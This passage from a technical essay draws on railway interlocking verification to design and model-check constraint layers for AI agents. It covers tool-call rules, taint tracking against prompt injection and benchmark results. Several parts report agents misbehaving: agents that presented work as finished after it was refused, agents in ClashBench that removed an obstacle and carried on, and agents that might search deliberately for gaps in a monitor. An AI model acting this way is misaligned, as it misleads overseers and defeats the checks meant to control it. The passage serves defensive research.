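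Schneider's analysis also implies that several monitors placed one after another enforce all their rules together, so one team can write the check on claims and another the check on spending. Each added monitor can only reduce what agents are able to do.

### Rules at the tool call

Most current systems check an agent's tool calls just before they run. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. For example, if a payment (the event) is above some threshold (the condition), the user might have to confirm it before it goes through (the response).

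*Progent* (2025) sets permissions for each tool, including limits on the values an agent may pass to it. A language model can set these permissions from the user's request and update them as results come in, so that the agent has only the access the job needs. This suits work that nobody planned for, but if the model misreads the request, Progent will enforce the wrong permissions. Palumbo and colleagues instead require people to finalize FORGE's rules before the run starts, as railway engineers do. FORGE can use a language model to translate a written policy into rules, but somebody must then check the translation.

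FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a database language. One of them stops an agent from leaking private data under the influence of a document it has read:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The rule blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, may carry sensitive data, and is "tainted", meaning that untrusted text may have influenced it. Two more rules define an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. A matching pair of rules covers sensitive data.

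Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and the document contains hidden instructions to send internal data to an outsider:

| Event | Tainted | Carries sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | No | No |
| The agent receives the supplier's document | Yes | No |
| The agent receives an internal file | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries to email an outsider | Yes | Yes |

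The email meets all three conditions, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would have allowed the same tool call if the agent had not opened the internal file. A rule about the email tool alone would have to treat both cases the same way. FORGE blocks the email whether or not the agent was deceived by the instructions.

To find these dependencies, FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another, even across agents. If one agent summarizes the internal file and a second agent uses the summary to write the email, the email depends on the file. A monitor that tracked each agent separately would find nothing sensitive in the second agent's history. FORGE records every possible influence, so it sometimes blocks harmless actions. A missing link is more dangerous, because the rule would then let a harmful action through.

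Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system of five agents that look for evidence that a drug causes a particular health problem. An agent was allowed to query the US drug-label database only if a supervisor had approved that instance of the agent and the user had the right role. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. All the answers were correct in both sets of trials. Blocked agents asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

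This is good evidence that fixed rules can govern several agents at once, but the agents were not competing for anything. FORGE's language could express a rule against writing to a resource that another agent holds. But before allowing or refusing an action, FORGE waits only for events that may have influenced that action. Two agents that request the same free resource at the same moment have not influenced each other, so both requests could pass unless the layer also recorded each claim in the same step as the check.

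### When blocking helps agents finish

Refusing some requests can increase the amount of work agents complete. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The airline part has 50 tasks and a long written policy. Its tools carry out any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking without getting an error. In 78% of failed runs, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

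Reddy and colleagues put four fixed checks, or gates, in front of the tools. Each gate read the database and refused a change that broke a particular rule. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, got the reason for the refusal and could try something else. It made five attempts at each task:

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, first experiment | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Successful runs, repeat with 15 new attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
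| Chance that all five attempts at a task succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The gates helped because the benchmark is scored on the final state of the database, which a forbidden change usually makes wrong. In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate relied on the database, so the lie made no difference. Agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 attempts, and agents without it succeeded in at most one of 16.

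Nearly all the benefit came from the gate on cancellations, which fired 161 times without a mistake. The gate on baggage fired 42 times and was right only twice. In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks. They cannot tell how much of the gain came from the refusals and how much from the explanations.

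Palumbo and colleagues found a smaller gain with stronger models. FORGE raised average success on the airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with it. On a different benchmark, AgentDojo, they paid for security with completed work. There, planted text tries to redirect the agent:

| AgentDojo, with the user's request repeated to the agent | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
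|---|---|---|
| No rules | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE, rules on where each value came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, stricter rules on all untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The stricter rules stopped only slightly more attacks but blocked far more ordinary work. They often blocked actions the task needed, while the airline gates mostly blocked actions that would have spoiled the task.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a gate's reliability depends on the information it uses. Their gate used a language model to match each request to a step in the project. When another model reworded the requests, the matching was still right about 97.6% of the time, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. On a benchmark that depends on recognising when an intended action is due, a gate that relied on the model's judgement lowered Qwen3.6-35B's success from 63% to 55%. About 17 of every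 22 actions the gate refused were correct. A constraint layer should therefore use rules based on facts it can read directly, such as who holds a file, and avoid rules that require interpreting what somebody meant.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives a much bleaker picture. In one study it highlights, a safety check intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of the finding as "Very Low", their lowest grade, partly because it rests on one study.

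That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,970 runs of two fairly small models on an earlier version of the same benchmark. Its safety check, called a verifier, was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. The verifier reviewed each proposed action against the policy and could send it back for revision. The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks.

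The low rate of safe completion was there before anyone added the verifier:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

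Dantas and colleagues summarize the claim as enforcement reducing safe completion. But in Sah and colleagues' results, safe completion was slightly higher with the verifier in three of the four settings and zero with or without it in the fourth. These models almost never finished a task without breaking a rule, even with the verifier.

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on the retail tasks involved customer details that the model had made up. The verifier had instructions to approve every search for a customer's record, but the final audit counted a search with invented details as a violation. This may explain why so many violations remained even though the verifier intercepted so much. A fixed gate with the same gap in its rules would have let the same actions through. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that checks whether each identifier came from an earlier result.

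The study is also weak evidence that agents look for ways around a refusal. Its printed example of invented details comes from a run with no verifier. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled. In a similar case from Reddy and colleagues, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts.

Recovery after a refusal therefore seems to be the weak point, and it probably depends on both the model and the message. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the agent presented the work as finished after 70 of 86 refusals, because it learned of the refusal only on the next turn. When the gate reported refusals immediately, the agent did this after none of 89. Offering the agent another way to do the job, as LeaseGuard did, can also help.

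The "tax" in the title is the extra computing that a verifier requires. Runs with one used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Fixed rules need far less computing. FORGE's median decision on the airline tasks took less than a millisecond.

### Mistakes and deliberate search

Engineers built interlockings to guard against signallers' mistakes and equipment failures. A signaller whose lever will not move has no reason to look for another way to send two trains into the same section, because the signaller does not want a collision. An agent may not want to cause damage either, but the refusal keeps it from finishing its task. Some agents in ClashBench removed the obstacle and continued.

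Anderson drew this distinction for the shared computers of 1972, which offered limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attempts to get past their controls. The danger was greatest where users could write their own programs, as an agent with a command line can.

A small gap in the rules matters much more when someone is looking for it. Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's possible actions would do harm and get past the layer. A single random mistake has a 0.1% chance of being such an action, but the chance that a thousand independent random attempts include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A capable agent would not choose at random, so it could find one sooner. A low failure rate in tests with accidental conflicts is therefore weak evidence of how well the layer would stop an agent that keeps trying.

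Computer security is a better guide here than the railway. Palumbo and colleagues assume that an agent may attempt anything, and their guarantee does not cover any policy that lets agents alter the rules or the monitor. The enforcement layer has to run under an account that the agents cannot use, and its rules should protect the resource whichever command an agent tries.

The constraint layer should also refuse an action, and report the problem to a person, when an agent persists after rejections or when the layer's own software fails. In Sah and colleagues' system, if the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the third went ahead. This happened in 28 runs, and only one succeeded, so ending those runs would have lost only one success. Reddy and colleagues' gates allowed an action if the gate's own code crashed, to avoid wrongly blocking legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark,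 but a railway interlocking with the same fault would show a green signal when its code crashed.

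## Checking an interlocking with a model checker

An interlocking's rules can be wrong even when all its equipment works. Busard and colleagues describe how Belgian railways looked for such mistakes in a station's data. The engineer who wrote the data tested it first. An independent tester then tried every command, varying each of its conditions through all possible values, and the engineer in charge of the project reviewed the data. This process catches simple omissions, such as a signal that fails to check a track section. It is much less likely to catch mistakes that appear only when several requests overlap, because people can't try all the combinations.

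A model checker is a program that tests a property against every state a model can reach. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a series of steps from the starting state to one that breaks the property.

### The procedure at the passing station

The passing station with eight routes is small enough to show the whole procedure:

1. Model the interlocking from its own data.
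2. Model the trains from a separate source.
3. State the properties that must hold.
4. Run the checker.
5. Read the counterexample, correct the fault and run the checker again.

The model of the interlocking has two sets of points, each leading to T1 or T2, and eight routes, each set or unset. The interlocking sets a route if the elements in the route's entry are empty and no other set route uses them. It moves the points in the same step. The signal shows proceed while the route is set and those elements are empty. The interlocking releases the route once the train has cleared the points and reached the end of the route.

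Two trains, A and B, can each be in one of seven places: W, P1, T1, T2, P2, E or away from the station. A train waits at a red signal, may pass a green one, and then goes wherever the points lead. The model also assumes that neighbouring stations never send a train onto a line that another train occupies or has a route to enter.

The trains' paths come from the track layout, as in Busard and colleagues' model of Namêche. If they came from the conflict table, an element missing from a route's entry would also be missing from the train's path.

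The model has 2² × 2⁸ × 7² = 50,176 raw states, but the interlocking should prevent most of them. With a correct conflict table, either no route is set, or one of the eight is, or one of the 14 pairs that do not conflict. That leaves 1 + 8 + 14 = 23 of the 256 route combinations, so at most 4 × 23 × 49 = 4,508 states are reachable.

The properties come in two kinds. Some describe the danger itself, for example that A and B are never in the same place unless both are away. Others describe the rules that should prevent it, for example that routes 1 and 3 are never both set:

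¬(route 1 set ∧ route 3 set)

Now suppose somebody deletes T1 from the entry for route 3, which runs from E to T1. The entry then lists only P2, so the interlocking no longer treats routes 1 and 3 as conflicting. With A waiting at W and B at E, the shortest counterexamples have six steps. This is one of them:

| Step | Event | P1 leads to | P2 leads to | Routes set | Train A | Train B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
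| 0 | Start | T2 | T2 | None | W | E |
| 1 | The interlocking sets route 1 | T1 | T2 | 1 | W | E |
| 2 | The interlocking sets route 3 | T1 | T1 | 1, 3 | W | E |
| 3 | A passes its green signal | T1 | T1 | 1, 3 | P1 | E |
| 4 | B passes its green signal | T1 | T1 | 1, 3 | P1 | P2 |
| 5 | A enters T1 | T1 | T1 | 1, 3 | T1 | P2 |
| 6 | B enters T1 and hits A | T1 | T1 | 1, 3 | T1 | T1 |

The trains collide at step 6, but the property about routes 1 and 3 already fails at step 2, which makes the faulty entry easier to find. Busard and colleagues wrote their second set of properties for the same purpose.

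An engineer might respond by adding a line that makes route 3 exclude route 1, without putting T1 back. That would remove this counterexample, but the checker would return a different one, because the new line restores only one of the two protections the deletion removed. Train A runs into T1 and stops, the interlocking releases route 1, and route 3 then clears for B because its entry still does not require T1 to be empty.

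### Finding the fault in a counterexample

Counterexamples from real systems are much harder to read because they typically contain thousands or even millions of yes-or-no variables, most of them unrelated to the fault (Eriksson, 2026, *Why does it fail?*). Eriksson wrote a program that explains a counterexample in railway terms and tried it on another small layout with eight routes. The deliberate fault, similar to the missing T1, was that the rule for signal 21 no longer checked that track 1 was empty.

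The program starts from the failed property and repeatedly replaces each statement with its definition. Signal 21 is green, but the route from it to signal 31 is unsafe. That route is unsafe because it is not empty, and it is not empty because track 1 is occupied. The fault is that the rule for signal 21 does not use the detector for track 1, which correctly shows the track as occupied.

The explanation also had two branches that did not lead to the fault. One explained why the signal was green, and the other why a different route from the same signal was unsafe. Eriksson sees no obvious way for a program to choose the right branch, since that would require understanding what the system is for. A single counterexample seldom reveals every fault, so engineers have to rule out the situation they have already found and run the checker again.

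### Fourteen routes at Namêche

Busard and colleagues applied the procedure to Namêche, where the 14 routes share seven sets of points and seven track circuits. A translator turned the station's data into a model for the model checker NuSMV. The researchers wrote the properties by hand from the track layout: 132 invariants, which must hold in every reachable state, and seven temporal formulas, which also involve what happens next. One temporal formula requires that whenever a train occupies the first track circuit of a route and has triggered the detector there, the signal at the start of the route is red in the next state, whatever else happens.

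To test the properties, they put errors into the data. When they left out the lock on one section of a route, the checker found that two trains could collide while using that section in opposite directions. The checker detected the violations in these tests, but the 139 properties might still miss other mistakes.

Checking the invariants took less than fifteen minutes, but the seven formulas took NuSMV about 100 hours. The researchers' own algorithm cut this to ten hours with two changes. First, it left out the condition that every train eventually moves, which the model included because it let trains wait at green signals. NuSMV took this condition into account for each formula, although it could not affect the result. Second, the algorithm reused the set of reachable states already computed for the invariants and checked in one operation that a formula held in all of them, whereas NuSMV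 worked backwards through the model for each formula.

They used the same set to list which routes the interlocking would allow together. At Namêche there were 32 groups of three compatible routes and none of four. An engineer can compare such a list with the intended one. At the passing station, the list would have 15 compatible pairs instead of 14, and the extra pair would be routes 1 and 3.

### When the states multiply

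Each added component multiplies the number of states, a problem known as **state explosion**. Suppose a single line joins the passing station to an identical one. The railway then has four sets of points, 16 routes and 12 places for each train, counting "away" as a place. Doubling the size of the railway raises the number of raw states from 50,176 to 2⁴ × 2¹⁶ × 12², or about 151 million.

**Symbolic model checking** uses formulas to represent sets of states instead of listing each state. For example, the formula "route 1 is unset" describes 25,088 states of the passing station. The checker starts with a formula for the initial state, works out a formula for all the states reachable in one more step, and repeats this until it finds no new states. NuSMV stores these formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions that share their common parts.

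The diagrams can themselves become too large. In *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016), Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues modelled Braine l'Alleud, a Belgian station with 32 routes. NuSMV had not finished after a day. Even with only 16 of the routes allowed, working out the reachable states took six days.

A newer algorithm called IC3 checked ten invariants on the full model in 80 seconds. IC3 builds a description that includes all the reachable states and perhaps some others, then tightens it until no step can lead outside it. If every state in that description satisfies an invariant, so does every reachable state. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older method, which can test further invariants quickly once it has calculated the exact set of reachable states, but this only helps if it can finish that calculation.

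**Induction** also avoids exploring every state. To prove a property P, a program shows that P holds at the start and that no single step can break it:

- I(s) ⟹ P(s)
- P(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⟹ P(s′)

Here I(s) means that s is a starting state, and T(s, s′) means that the system can go from s to s′ in one step. If both statements are true, P holds forever, however many states there are.

Iliasov and colleagues use one-step induction in SafeCap, a program for checking British interlockings. A typical interlocking has about 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states, but only about 10,000 ways to update its state. With around 50 properties, SafeCap has to check about 500,000 statements of the form "if this property held before this update, it holds afterwards". The number of statements grows in proportion to the size of the interlocking. In one project with 190 routes and 112,560 possible updates, the check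 took 265 seconds.

Strictly speaking, SafeCap is a theorem prover rather than a model checker, and its proof can fail even when the interlocking is safe. The second statement covers every state in which P holds, including states the system can never reach. Suppose the model records locks separately from routes, and P is the property that routes 1 and 3 are never both set. SafeCap must then consider a state in which route 1 is set but T1 is unlocked. The interlocking never reaches that state, but if it did, it would accept route 3 and break P, so the proof fails.

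One remedy is to add a fact that excludes the impossible state, in this case that a set route's tracks are always locked. Another is **k-induction**, which assumes that P has held for k successive states before the step in question:

P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⟹ P(sₖ)

The program must also check directly that P holds in the first k states of every run. Looking further back excludes an impossible state if every path of that many steps leading to it breaks P. This does not help if the system could have stayed in impossible states that satisfy P for all those steps, so engineers sometimes need both remedies.

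Haxthausen and colleagues describe how k-induction made it possible to check the whole Danish regional line, with its 179 routes, at once. The check for collisions and derailments took 14,352 seconds, or about four hours.

### Cutting a railway into parts

Train movements at one end of a large station often have little effect on the other end. If both ends are checked together, the program still has to consider every combination of movements across them. Engineers can avoid this by checking the parts separately, but then they have to prove that the whole station is safe if each part is.

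Limbrée and colleagues divided Braine l'Alleud station into two halves that share its platforms. Each platform has two locks, a and b, one for each direction. Whenever a signal in the left half clears for platform 1, that half must ensure that a is locked and b is free. Whenever a signal in the right half clears for the same platform, that half must ensure that b is locked and a is free. If both halves meet these requirements, the two signals cannot be green at the same time, because a would have to be both locked and free. Checking four such properties this way took less than 28 seconds, compared with 1,242 seconds for the whole station.

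Haxthausen and colleagues use a program that cuts the track between two neighbouring sections and adds a border section to each part, with signals for trains entering and leaving. It then generates a conflict table for each part and checks the parts as if they were separate railways. This method does not need separate promises for each platform. *Compositional Verification of Railway Interlocking Systems* (Haxthausen and Fantechi, 2023) proves that if the parts are safe, so is the whole network.

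The proof depends on the cut being legal. Dividing a network may require cutting several tracks at once, and the complete cut must meet three conditions:

1. It leaves exactly two parts.
2. It does not cross any route more than once.
3. It does not separate points or signals that provide flank protection from the track they protect.

The third condition matters because flank protection can link places some distance apart. At Panthong, for example, if a cut separated signal 17 from points 102, a check of the part containing the signal could not confirm that those points were locked.

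Each part can be cut again in the same way. Haxthausen and colleagues report these times:

| Network | Routes | Checked whole | Checked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish regional line | 179 | 14,352 s | 5,383 s |
| Part of Florence's main station | 124 | 51,771 s | 20,948 s |
| Belgian station | 48 | 2,387 s | 778 s |
| Tramway line designed for the test | 62 | 28,206 s | 160 s |
| Flying junction designed for the test | 40 | 55,854 s | 370 s |

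The flying junction, where tracks cross on bridges, took almost four times as long to check whole as the Danish line, although it has fewer than a quarter as many routes. Many of its routes can be in use at the same time, so the checker had to consider far more combinations of train movements. Cutting the junction into four similar parts removed most of those combinations.

The Danish line benefited less because one station, Køge, took 5,170 of the 5,383 seconds. The published table lists the saving for the whole line as 72.49%, but the times in the table work out to 62.5%. Cutting a line between stations stops helping once the most complicated station takes up most of the total time.

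Haxthausen and colleagues therefore propose dividing the railway until each part is either a stretch of plain track or a single set of points with track on each side. They have already checked these patterns, so a railway made up only of them would need no further model checking. *Formal Verification of Railway Interlockings* (2025), written with the Belgian infrastructure manager Infrabel, also proposes a library of parts that engineers check once and reuse.

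Flank protection also limits this approach, because points that protect each other must stay in the same part, and that part no longer matches one of the simple patterns. A paper presented at RSSRail (2025), a railway safety conference, extends the proof to networks with flank protection. Without such an extension, the method would exclude many ordinary stations.

### One proof for every station

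Each proof so far applies to one station or line. The Italian infrastructure manager RFI writes a general interlocking logic for a whole class of stations, then supplies each station's layout as data. Researchers first tried to check each station's program separately, but *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi, 2024) reports that this became impractical because even one station's program was too large. A successful check would also have covered only that station.

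They instead tried to prove the general logic for any number of routes and tracks, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In a simplified example, a route can become active only if all its tracks are free, and it then locks them. The property was that two routes sharing a track are never active together. Dafny could not prove this by one-step induction, for the reason given above: it had to allow for an active route whose tracks were free. A second program, a model checker for systems of any size, found the missing fact in less than a second:

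If a route uses a track and that track is free, the route is not active.

With this fact added, the proof succeeded. The example was much simpler than a real interlocking, and the researchers had picked the relevant variables by hand.

Later work applied similar methods to RFI's own designs. *Formal Analysis of a Railway Signaling Block Designed in AIDA* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) examines the logic that chooses signal colours. Dafny failed to prove the expected properties, and the researchers investigated and found real bugs. Dafny still failed after they corrected the logic, so they ran a model checker on a reduced version. The model checker found more violations and returned readable counterexamples, whereas Dafny had reported only that it could not complete the proof. The two kinds of tool seem to work well together, since a failed proof may mean either a bug or a missing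 fact.

In *Verification of Configurable SRA Systems* (2026), Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues proved that the signal logic sets the colours correctly at the end of each control cycle, in every permitted configuration. They also proved 25 safety properties of a system that authorises maintenance workers to enter the track. Those 25 proofs took just over eight minutes in total with the fastest method. Four of the properties needed extra facts, which the researchers supplied by hand. They have yet to show that the C program running on the railway behaves exactly like the model they checked.

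A general proof is efficient because each new station needs only a check that its data meets the stated conditions. Separating the proof from the data might also suit a constraint layer for AI agents, because its list of resources would probably change more often than its code. But errors in the data then matter more. In the 2024 example, two routes count as incompatible only if their lists share a track. If somebody deletes T1 from the list for route 3, routes 1 and 3 no longer count as incompatible, and trains on them can collide even though the proof is still valid.

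### Use on working railways

Railways therefore also check the data itself. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that compare a station's data with a list of formal rules. In an early trial at Siemens, staff planted three errors in a data set, and the ProB model checker found all three, plus a real mistake that manual review had missed. Engineers used to write a new checking program for each line, but now they can usually change the list of rules and keep the program.

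Paris has some of the longest experience with proving interlockings safe. In *Industrialising a proof-based verification approach of computerised interlocking systems*, Behnia, Mammar and colleagues proved that an interlocking in service on metro line 3bis prevents collisions and derailments. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the operator RATP tried the method there in 2009 alongside conventional testing, then used it for interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. France's Argos programme began checking interlockings from Hitachi and Thales in 2023 and was still checking them in 2026. Customers of another commercial checker include New York City Transit and Britain's Network Rail.

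In *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021), Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues still described companies' use of such methods as rather limited. They blamed this more on the difficulty of fitting the tools into existing ways of working than on the tools being immature. Ter Beek and colleagues say that RATP, SNCF, Alstom and Siemens routinely use model checking on interlockings. Both accounts could be right, since a few large organisations may use a method routinely while most others do not.

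The British experience gives the best picture of what such checks find. Iliasov and colleagues ran SafeCap on 26 main-line interlockings. Six were trials on data with known errors, which SafeCap found in minutes, compared with weeks for manual checking. The other 20 were live commercial projects. The reported violations fell into four groups:

- **Errors** needed correction.
- **Vulnerabilities** were safe for the moment, but only because of some other rule that an engineer might later change without noticing the connection.
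- **Intentional violations** allowed something useful, such as one train coupling to another.
- **False positives** came from limitations in how the researchers had stated the properties.

A signalling engineer still has to sort the results into these groups. The vulnerabilities may be the most useful finding, because an interlocking that contains them would pass ordinary testing. At the time of the study, SafeCap only supplemented manual checks and tests. Its developers were preparing the safety case they would need before it could replace any of them.

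An error in the checking program could hide a mistake in the interlocking. ter Beek and colleagues say that some railway projects therefore have a second, independent program check the first one's results. The European software standard strongly recommends formal methods for interlockings, which belong to its highest safety level.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the model, which may be wrong. *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) applied a new kind of check to a published interlocking model that earlier researchers had used as a case study, and found a bug in it.

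Every model also leaves things out to keep the number of states manageable. Busard and colleagues ignored train speeds and level crossings, and covered only stations with a single interlocking. In their model, trains could wait at a green signal but never stopped once they had started. A proof from such a model cannot show that approach locking lasts long enough for a train to brake, since that depends on speed.

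**Layout data.** Taking the trains' paths from a separate source does not expose an error that appears in both sources. If the plan leaves out a siding that joins T1, the siding will be missing from both the simulated trains' paths and the interlocking. Iliasov and colleagues report that most British plans exist only as PDF images or drawing files, from which software cannot easily extract the signalling information. Preparing the plan is the only stage of SafeCap's process that its developers have not automated.

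SafeCap's results hold only if the trackside equipment matches the plan and the interlocking's inputs and outputs are wired correctly. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires from the detectors for T1 and T2. If a train stood in T1 while T2 was empty, the interlocking would read T1 as empty and could clear a signal into it, even though every rule in the program was correct.

**Sensors.** In the model of the passing station, the interlocking always has the trains' true positions. A real interlocking relies only on train detection, and rust on the rails can make an occupied track read as empty. Iliasov and colleagues leave the hardware that reads these inputs to a separate safety case. A more detailed model could include false readings, but no interlocking can protect a train it cannot detect.

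The passing station and Namêche models both assume that trains obey signals. Iliasov and colleagues call it "almost hopeless" to prove the complete absence of collisions, partly because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass a red signal. SafeCap therefore checks whether an interlocking follows 55 signalling principles, including the rules for overlaps. The proof covers only compliance with these principles. The claim that following them makes a railway safe enough rests on the long experience and expert review that engineers used to develop them.

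**Missing properties.** A checker tests only the properties that someone has written down. At Namêche, the no-collision property required that the fronts of two trains never be in the same place. Alone, it could miss a train running into the back of a longer one. Another property reduced that risk by requiring every track circuit on a route to be clear before the route's signal showed proceed. If the researchers had forgotten that property, the checker could not have detected the omission.

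Nearly all the proofs described here concern safety, not liveness. Eriksson points out that forcing signal 21 to stay red would have made the failed check succeed. Busard and colleagues left a liveness property, that every train entering a route eventually leaves it, for later work.

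## Checking a constraint layer for AI agents

To prove an interlocking safe, engineers assume that the signaller may make any request at any moment, and check whether the equipment can ever respond dangerously. Nobody can reduce a language model's behaviour to a list of rules, but engineers can treat it the same way, by letting each agent in the formal model request anything at any time and checking only the constraint layer. If no sequence of requests can violate the safety property, a confused or hijacked agent cannot violate it either. Palumbo and colleagues start from the same assumption in FORGE. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, likewise suggests verifying an "envelope" around the language model.

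### A lease with 54 states

Suppose two agents, A and B, share one resource. Each agent is idle, waiting or working. The layer records who holds the resource (A, B or nobody) and whether the holder's lease has expired. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 raw states. The invariant is that the agents never work on the resource together:

¬(A working ∧ B working)

Four kinds of step are possible:

- **Request:** an idle agent starts waiting.
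- **Grant:** if nobody holds the resource or the lease has expired, the layer makes a waiting agent the holder with a fresh lease, and that agent starts working.
- **Expiry:** the holder's lease runs out.
- **Finish:** a working agent becomes idle. If it was the holder, the layer records that nobody holds the resource.

The model does not specify when agents ask or how long they work. A model checker finds this counterexample:

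| Step | Event | A | B | Holder | Lease expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Idle | Idle | Nobody | No |
| 1 | A requests the resource | Waiting | Idle | Nobody | No |
| 2 | The layer grants it to A | Working | Idle | A | No |
| 3 | B requests the resource | Working | Waiting | A | No |
| 4 | A's lease expires | Working | Waiting | A | Yes |
| 5 | The layer grants it to B | Working | Working | B | No |

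The simplest correction is to grant the resource only when nobody holds it. The system can then reach only 12 of the 54 states, all of which satisfy the invariant. In four of them, nobody holds the resource and each agent is idle or waiting. In the other eight, the holder is working and the other agent is idle or waiting.

This correction makes the lease useless, though, because B waits forever if A crashes while holding the resource. The check does not reveal this, because the invariant covers only safety and the model does not distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one.

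A better rule withdraws A's access in the same step that grants the resource to B. A goes from working to idle, the system still reaches only the same 12 states, and B no longer has to wait if A crashes while holding the resource. But the proof now assumes that the resource rejects A's late commands, for example by checking fencing numbers. The model also has no state for a half-finished job, so it does not cover whatever A left behind.

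If the holder and the layer run on different machines, they also need a rule about clocks. In the protocol that *PaxosLease Revisited* examines, the holder stops acting after a time D_P on its own clock, and the machines that granted the lease refuse everyone else for a time D_A on theirs. If each clock may run fast or slow by a fraction ρ, safety requires:

D_P(1 + ρ) ≤ D_A(1 − ρ)

For a seven-second lease and clocks accurate to 1%, the machines must refuse others for at least 7.14 seconds.

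Two open-source systems used the original 2012 version of this protocol, although nobody had model-checked it. Model checking led to changes in three rules, two of which were necessary for safety. Under the old rules, the lease could end up with two owners if just one of the machines granting it restarted during a renewal. The checker also found a counterexample in a variant that confused a restarted process with its earlier self. This counterexample was 43 states long, so a reviewer would be unlikely to find it by hand.

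### Computing the layer from the property

Engineers can also compute the layer from the property instead of writing it first and checking it afterwards. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the theory for this, called **supervisory control**, in the 1980s. It separates events that a supervisor can disable from events that it cannot. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply it to AI agents. Their supervisor can refuse an agent's tool call, but it cannot refuse the result of a call already made, a person's decision or an incident. The computation works backwards from the danger:

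1. List the reachable states and remove the forbidden ones.
2. Remove every state from which an event that nobody can disable leads to a removed state.
3. Remove every state from which the job can no longer finish without passing through a removed state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The supervisor allows every action that leads to a remaining state and refuses the rest. No other safe supervisor that always leaves a way to finish can allow more. If the computation removes the starting state, no such supervisor exists.

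In the lease model, only a grant can lead to both agents working, and the layer can refuse grants. The computed rule is therefore to refuse B a grant while A is working. The layer can apply this rule only if it can detect whether A is working, which it may not be able to do after a crash. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that a supervisor can enforce a specification exactly only if the specification is both controllable and observable. Roughly, the supervisor must be able to disable the events it needs to and observe enough to determine when to disable them.

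Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and starts a rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. The first realistic version of their model had 30 reachable states, and the computed supervisor never let the agent deploy anything. Once a rollout had started, the infrastructure would complete it without further permission, even if an incident had frozen releases in the meantime. The supervisor could disable neither the incident nor the completion of the rollout.

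Gu and Zhu fixed this by splitting the rollout in two, with a separate publishing step that the supervisor could refuse. A rule about when to start the rollout would not have worked, because nobody can block an incident the way an interlocking locks points. Of the new model's 32 states, the computation removed only the two forbidden ones, and the agent could deploy.

The most permissive supervisor may still cause many refusals. A refused agent usually tries again, and each attempt requires a call to the language model. Suppose the tests and the scan can run in either order, and an agent that has run only the tests asks to deploy too early 90% of the time. Gu and Zhu calculate that leaving the order free adds an average of 4.4 refusals per run, while forcing the scan to go first adds only 1.2. Forcing the order is worthwhile when the probability of a premature request is above 43/60, or about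 72%. A wrong estimate would waste time but would not reduce safety, because the stricter supervisor only removes permissions. These figures assume that a refusal does not change what the agent asks for next, but a real agent may well adapt or give up.

### Shields for several learning agents

In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward, researchers call a computed layer of this kind a **shield**. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) developed shields for a single learner. Their main drawback, according to the paper, is that someone has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

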